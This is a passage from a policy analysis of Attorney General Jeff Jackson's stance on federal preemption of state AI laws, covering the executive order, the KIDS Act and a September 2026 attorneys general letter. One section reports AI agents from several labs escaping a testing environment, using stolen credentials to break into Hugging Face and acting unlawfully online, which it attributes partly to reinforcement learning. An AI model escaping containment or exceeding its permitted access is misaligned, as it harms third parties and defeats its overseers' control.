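An executive order is mainly an instruction to federal officials, and can override state law only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. Congress has passed no statute that lets a president set aside state AI laws. Trump seems to accept this, since he tells officials to act "consistent with applicable law" and asks for legislation. Alan Butler, who runs the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes him in a review of the order's first year.

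The administration therefore has to persuade courts, and its arguments vary in strength. The Constitution limits how far states may burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court read that limit narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), rejecting a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A First Amendment challenge to a law that makes developers publish information may be more promising, depending on what they must publish.

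The FTC argues that a state law forcing a model to give false answers would conflict with federal law, which forbids companies to deceive consumers. The argument is sound if a state law does force false answers. Whether Colorado's did is disputed, and an FTC policy statement can't settle that question for a court.

The threat to withhold money could be more effective, because a state might give up a law to avoid losing a grant. Weiser called such withholding "unlawful and unconstitutional." Congress decides how to spend federal money, and agencies can usually add only the conditions that a statute allows. States had already won on similar grounds. Jackson took part in a 2025 case in which, according to Basden, a judge found that the administration had frozen funds "without regard to Congress's authority to control spending." But in another case, about medical research grants, the Supreme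 Court ruled that the states had gone to the wrong court. States that lost discretionary grants over their AI laws could run into the same problem.

### Results by late 2026

Colorado is the clearest example of what the order has done so far. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

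The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but the suit was only one source of pressure. Businesses had objected to the law for some time, and Weiser had asked legislators to revise it in September 2025, before Trump signed the order. The suit may have hastened the change or made it larger. Because Colorado replaced the law, the court did not rule on whether the federal government's arguments were correct.

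The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20. The FTC missed its March deadline. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement, under which federal law would preempt a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Attorneys general have also written to the FCC to defend state oversight, arguing that state authorities are often the first to receive consumers' complaints.

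Broadband Breakfast describes the broadband condition but names no state that has lost money under it. The threat alone may have led some legislators to drop their bills, but states passed many new AI laws in 2026 despite the order.

In November 2026 the Justice Department created another task force, which will coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The AI Litigation Task Force, by contrast, has the "sole responsibility" under the order of challenging state laws.

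### "Gets the sequence backward"

Jackson responded the day after Trump signed the order. "If Congress wants a national framework for AI, it should pass one," he said in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Statement on AI Executive Order* (2025). He argued that the order "gets the sequence backward" by trying to block state protections now and hoping Congress will act later. If Congress then did nothing, he said, "we could end up with zero safeguards against AI abuse."

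He also conceded that "overregulation has risks" and that America needs to lead on AI. He ended with "Let's see Congress actually pass a national AI framework, then let's talk." This position is more limited than James's, because Jackson was objecting to preemption before a federal law exists. He left open what he would accept afterward, including whether a federal framework should be a floor or a ceiling.

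Jackson's point about sequence is good, and Trump's order partly supports it by calling for action against state laws "until such a national standard exists." The administration could answer that it was targeting only the "most onerous and excessive" laws, which is much narrower than a ten-year ban on enforcing nearly all of them. Jackson did not address that difference. He warned about "wiping out" the kinds of laws that protect people from abusers, scammers and robocallers, but the order does not mention such laws and could not have wiped them out by itself. His warning about "zero safeguards" fits the 2025 moratorium better.

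He gave a similar account to NC Newsline, a North Carolina news site, in an interview published on January 19, 2026 (Kingdollar, 2026, *As Jeff Jackson battles Trump, NC GOP threatens to leave him with*). He said Congress's most likely response to a major new technology is "to do virtually nothing." As he had in June, he considered that a far greater danger than a patchwork. He added that the state legislators he had spoken to, whom he didn't name, generally agreed it would be bad if executive action made all of North Carolina's AI laws obsolete, and he called their response "refreshingly bipartisan." His priorities for the year included voice cloning, deepfakes and AI robocalls.

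The task force said it would continue despite the order. Brown told NC Newsline that the situation was "a perfect demonstration" of why the Tenth Amendment matters, which reserves to the states or the people the powers not given to the federal government. He thought states were faster and "more nimble" than Washington. Jackson wanted to continue because he did not expect Congress to act. The order did not prevent them from continuing, since it does not apply to meetings between attorneys general or to safeguards that companies adopt voluntarily.

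### Senate Bill 58

Senate Bill 58, which the North Carolina Senate passed on party lines in March 2025, could also limit Jackson's power to challenge the order in court. It would bar the attorney general from bringing a case that would invalidate a president's executive order. Kingdollar describes the bill as requiring the legislature's permission for such suits.

The bill had stalled in the state House by September 2025, and in January 2026 Kingdollar reported that the House could still take it up. It lapses if the legislature elected in 2024 finishes its term without passing it. Basden doubted that it had enough support to override a veto by Governor Stein. When a senator asked what would happen if Jackson ignored the law, the bill's sponsor, Tim Moffitt, suggested repealing all the powers that state law gives the attorney general.

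Republicans supported the bill because of Jackson's lawsuits against the Trump administration, which they call frivolous and politically motivated. Most of those suits concerned federal funding, and the Republicans Kingdollar quotes did not criticize his position on AI. Jackson responds that he sues only when someone broke the law, the state was hurt and he can prove both. His office joined 18 suits against the administration in 2025, while some other Democratic attorneys general joined more than 60.

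The bill could still affect AI policy. If the administration withheld grants because of a North Carolina AI law, Jackson might be unable to challenge the order behind that decision. A victory by other states might not help North Carolina, because court orders in these funding cases often protect only the states that sued. If the Justice Department sued over a North Carolina AI law, Jackson could probably still defend it, because the court could decide whether the law was valid without striking down the president's order.

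## Federal bills that would replace or limit state rules, 2026

Through 2025, Jackson could argue that Congress wanted to block state AI laws without offering anything in their place. That became harder to argue in 2026, when members of Congress drafted federal rules for chatbots and for AI developers, and the House passed some of them. The debate then became about how strong the federal rules were and whether states could go further.

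### The KIDS Act

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), combines more than a dozen proposals on children's online safety. Its leaders are Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat. Most of the bill concerns social media, video games, privacy and pornography sites, but one part covers AI chatbots. The House passed it on June 29, 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) prints the text that members debated that day.

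The chatbot rules apply when a company knows, or should know, that a user is under 17. The company would have to:

- tell the user that the chatbot is an AI system, at the start of the first conversation and whenever the user asks;
- give details of a crisis hotline when the user brings up suicide;
- keep the chatbot from falsely claiming to be a licensed professional;
- adopt "reasonable policies" for suggesting a break after three hours of continuous use, and for dealing with sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

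These rules are modest. The bill defines sexual exploitation by reference to federal crimes such as enticement, trafficking and child pornography, so a sexual conversation between a chatbot and a 14-year-old might fall outside the definition. Jackson and other attorneys general had warned Congress about such conversations in November 2025. The bill would also require a company to supply the hotline details, but not to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm. It orders a four-year federal study on mental health more broadly.

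Social media platforms would have to adopt reasonable policies against four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs and similar products, and financial harm from deception. They would also have to turn on protective settings by default for users they know or should know are minors. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act is stronger in one important respect because it would impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable care that a product's design does not harm minors.

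### "Almost nothing"

Jackson and 43 other attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the KIDS Act. The letter is dated May 26, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act, H.R. 7757, Calls for Stronger Online Protections*, and Jackson announced it on June 3. Connecticut, Hawaii, Ohio and Tennessee led the letter. The same four states led a similar letter in February, which Jackson did not sign, according to the signatory list in the association's *40 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Congress* (2026).

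The signatories objected that the bill would broadly preempt state laws, including those on chatbots, and that it contained no general duty of care, but they supported the Senate's bill. Jackson said in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Opposes Federal Bill* (2026) that the state already had laws that hold technology companies accountable for harming children, and that the bill would "wipe them out and replace them with almost nothing."

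That is a poor description of the bill the House passed, though it may have been a fairer description of the bill Jackson was responding to. The table compares his office's objections with the June 29 text.

| Objection | House text of June 29 | Does the objection fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The bill overrides stronger state laws | Preempts only state laws that conflict with it, and saves those that give minors "greater protection" | No |
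| Platforms have no legal duty to protect children | Requires policies against four harms, but disclaims a duty of care | Partly |
| Platforms need not verify ages | True for social media, but pornography sites must check | Partly |
| Chatbots attached to larger platforms escape the rules | Exempts companies whose chat function is "incidental" to a site's main purpose | Partly |
| Companies may do market research on minors | Bans it for known minors, except to improve safety or privacy, or to comply with the law | No |
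| States can enforce the bill "on paper only" | States can sue for damages and court orders, with some limits | Mostly no |

The bill seems to have changed after Jackson spoke. A June 22 draft for the House floor (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had a separate section on state laws in the part about pornography, but that section was gone a week later. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) had complained in March that companies would be liable only if they knew a user was a child or deliberately ignored it. By June 29, most of the bill also covered companies that should have known. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, the Iowa Republican who wrote the section on market research, told the House that it allowed research on teenagers with a parent's consent. The text no longer allowed that, so she was probably describing an earlier version, to which Jackson's objection would have applied.

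Attorneys general of both parties also thought the earlier text would broadly preempt state laws. Gentner Drummond, Oklahoma's Republican attorney general, raised the same concern about state chatbot laws in his office's *Drummond encourages Congress to support stronger online protections for children* (2026). If they were right, the bill would have gone further than President Trump had asked, because he told his advisers in the December order not to recommend preempting state child safety laws.

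The duty of care is the hardest of these points. The clause only prevents courts from reading a duty of care into the bill's requirement to adopt policies. Platforms could still owe children a duty under state law, and a separate section preserves state tort law, including negligence claims. The trial lawyers' worry about the earlier version, that "there is no state negligence law if you owe no duty to kids", was reasonable. A company could still cite the clause as evidence that Congress didn't want such a duty, but that argument would probably fail because of the section preserving tort law.

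Jackson's office had a stronger argument about the exemption for incidental chat functions. The exemption makes sense for a shop with a customer service bot, but a social media company might also claim it for an AI assistant that millions of children use, by arguing that its site is mainly for sharing posts. That would be harder if the company also offered the assistant as a separate app, because the exemption protects a company only if the incidental function is the only reason it counts as a chatbot provider.

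A state would have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before suing under the act, if feasible. The FTC could join the case and appeal, but could not take it over. While a federal case against a company was pending, a state could not bring a new case under the act over the same violations. A weak federal suit could therefore delay a stronger state one, although the state could still sue under its own laws.

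The bill's savings clause names contract, tort and product liability law but not consumer protection law. The omission matters to Jackson, whose office is suing Meta and TikTok over alleged harms to minors. Those suits would probably survive anyway, because nothing in the bill obviously conflicts with them. Pallone also told the House that the drafters intended such suits to continue, though a court would give his statement less weight than the bill's text.

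The KIDS Act would have displaced little North Carolina law on chatbots. The state has no chatbot statute, and House Bill 375, which would require some businesses to disclose their use of AI, has stalled. The KIDS Act would have given North Carolina's children specific protections that the state legislature has not enacted.

### The sponsors' answer

Pallone told the House that the bill "is a floor, not a ceiling" and that states could still pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) reads the text the same way. It says a state law giving parents more controls than the bill requires could stand, but one forbidding gaming platforms to limit users' spending would probably be preempted, because the bill requires such limits to be available.

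Some disputes would remain, because two rules can differ without either being clearly more protective, and companies would have a reason to argue that a state's rule was merely different. But a state could safely require a chatbot to remind children every hour that it is a machine, since the bill requires that disclosure only at the start and on request.

Supporters also argued that waiting would do harm. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, acknowledged that the bill was not everything parents wanted but refused to make families wait "for a perfect bill that may never come." This is a good answer to critics of a federal minimum that states can exceed, but it would be much less convincing to critics of a federal limit on what states can require.

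The Senate sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act objected to the House's removal of the duty of care. In November, 45 attorneys general again asked Congress to pass the Senate's version (Jeter, 2026, *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online*). They had just reached a $17 billion settlement with Meta that includes daily time limits for users under 18. They argued for a federal law because a settlement with one company can't protect children across the whole industry (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort*).

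### Proposals for a wider AI law

The White House sent Congress its own legislative framework on March 20, 2026. Trump had asked in the December order for a law that would spare companies the cost of differing state rules by overriding conflicting state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

In the House, Trahan worked on a proposal with Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium. On June 4 they released a draft that would bar states from regulating AI for three years, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. The proposal led to the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). On November 19, Trahan set out a plan under which federal rules would set minimum standards that states could exceed.

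The choice between a three-year preemption and a federal floor matters a lot for the few states that regulate frontier models. If a three-year ban covered Illinois's audit requirement, for example, the state could not enforce it until the ban ended, whereas a floor would let the audits continue alongside any federal requirements. Developers would gain less uniformity from a floor, because they would still have to follow the strictest state. But a floor could reduce the number of differing state rules if most states were content to rely on the federal ones.

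A three-year ban would also address much of Jackson's complaint about a decade without safeguards, especially if federal rules took effect at the same time. His doubts about Congress would remain, since it could extend the ban when it expired.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which the existing federal ban on deceptive practices would preempt conflicting state laws. The statement contains no new protections for consumers. Jackson's argument about sequence applies to it, as it did to the executive order, because the FTC would limit state law before Congress had passed a framework.

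Jackson does not appear to have taken a public position on the White House framework, the Obernolte-Trahan proposal or the FTC statement, though he may have commented somewhere less prominent. His position on the Obernolte-Trahan proposal, a bipartisan attempt to write a national law, would matter most. He had said since 2025 that nobody was offering national safeguards in exchange for preemption, so his response to the proposal would show what exchange he might accept.

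### The letter of September 2026

In September, Jackson joined 25 other attorneys general in a letter asking congressional leaders to regulate the AI industry immediately. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) summarizes the letter and lists the signatories, who came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa.

The immediate cause was a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and other software, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. They had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which would probably have been a crime if a person had done it. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that some of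 their agents had also reached the open internet and acted unlawfully.

The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalizes it for failing. A model trained this way may learn to get around a restriction if doing so earns the reward. This plausibly explains part of what went wrong at OpenAI, but the testing environment also failed to contain the agents.

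The signatories wanted any federal law to include:

1. federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks;
2. government-led investigation of incidents, with public findings;
3. safety staff and systems inside companies, with leaders who can make critical decisions free of pressure for profit;
4. international cooperation on the pace of AI development, to prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people;
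5. a prohibition on preempting state laws, and full authority for states to enforce the federal rules.

Eastwood adds that they wanted safeguards against federal rules that weaken competition.

The signatories warned of threats to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, which go well beyond the scams, deepfakes and robocalls that Jackson emphasized in 2025. One of them, Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, spoke of "potentially existential risks" in KIRO 7's *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress* (2026). Jackson's signature doesn't show that he would describe the danger so strongly.

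States are also less suited to regulating the new concerns. A district attorney in North Carolina can prosecute someone for extortion with a fake image, but no state can negotiate with China over superintelligence. It would also make little sense for 50 states to each test the safety of the same model. The first four demands are therefore good arguments for a national law, and supporters of preemption could use some of them to argue for a single national standard.

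The fifth demand is compatible with the others because federal testing could coexist with state laws, as long as a state didn't require something that federal law forbade. States could also act as a backup if a federal agency were slow or lost its funding. California, New York and Illinois, the states with laws on frontier models, all signed.

The September letter drew fewer signatures than the November 2025 letter, which had 36, or the May letter against the KIDS Act, which had 44. Most Republican attorneys general did not sign it, including Derek Brown of Utah, who leads the AI Task Force with Jackson, though Drummond of Oklahoma did. Broad regulation of AI developers evidently has less support among Republican attorneys general than child safety or a state's right to make its own laws.

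### Did Jackson change his position?

In Axios' *Q&A with North Carolina attorney general Jeff Jackson* (June 2025), Jackson treated the choice between national safeguards and a patchwork of state rules as a fair debate that Congress had not yet reached. In December he wanted Congress to pass a framework first, "then let's talk." By September 2026 he had signed a letter asking Congress to rule out preemption in advance.

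Jackson's position may have hardened. Taken literally, the fifth demand requires any federal law to leave every state law standing, so a signatory would have to reject even an excellent federal law that barred stricter state rules. Jackson had not taken that position in 2025. He had since gained reasons to be less flexible. The administration had sued over Colorado's law, and the House had considered a children's bill that he believed would wipe out better state laws.

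The other reading is that his position stayed much the same. Jackson had said only that he would discuss a ceiling once Congress had acted, and by September Congress still had not passed a framework. The letter could be an opening position in that discussion. His objection to the KIDS Act, that strong state laws would give way to "almost nothing," also depended on what Congress was offering in return, which suggests that he did not oppose all preemption on principle.

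A joint letter is also weak evidence of what each signatory would ultimately accept. Colorado signed in September even though its attorney general, Weiser, had accepted in his 2025 letter that a strong federal framework could preempt state rules. Either Weiser changed his mind or he signed a demand stricter than his own view, and the same could be true of Jackson.

The wording of the demand is also slightly ambiguous. Eastwood, drawing on the release from Jackson's office, describes it as protecting "existing state laws", which might allow Congress to limit future ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) uses broader wording, that federal legislation "must not preempt state AI regulation", which fits the Illinois summary better.

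The September letter Jackson signed makes a stricter demand than anything he had said in his own name, so his public position hardened. The evidence that his own view changed is much weaker. If Congress passed strong rules that he could enforce and, in exchange, limited state laws on frontier models, he could accept the deal without contradicting his own statements from 2025 and June 2026, though he would have to abandon the letter's demand.

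### Federal legislation in early December 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December. The U.S. Congress' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) records that the KIDS Act was referred in the Senate on July 13, and the bill appears to have gone no further. For it to become law, the Senate would have to accept the House text or the two chambers would have to settle their differences, especially over the duty of care. Trahan's plan for a federal floor was only weeks old, and the FTC's statement was a proposal that Congress had no part in.

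The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors of the KIDS Act and the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce them.
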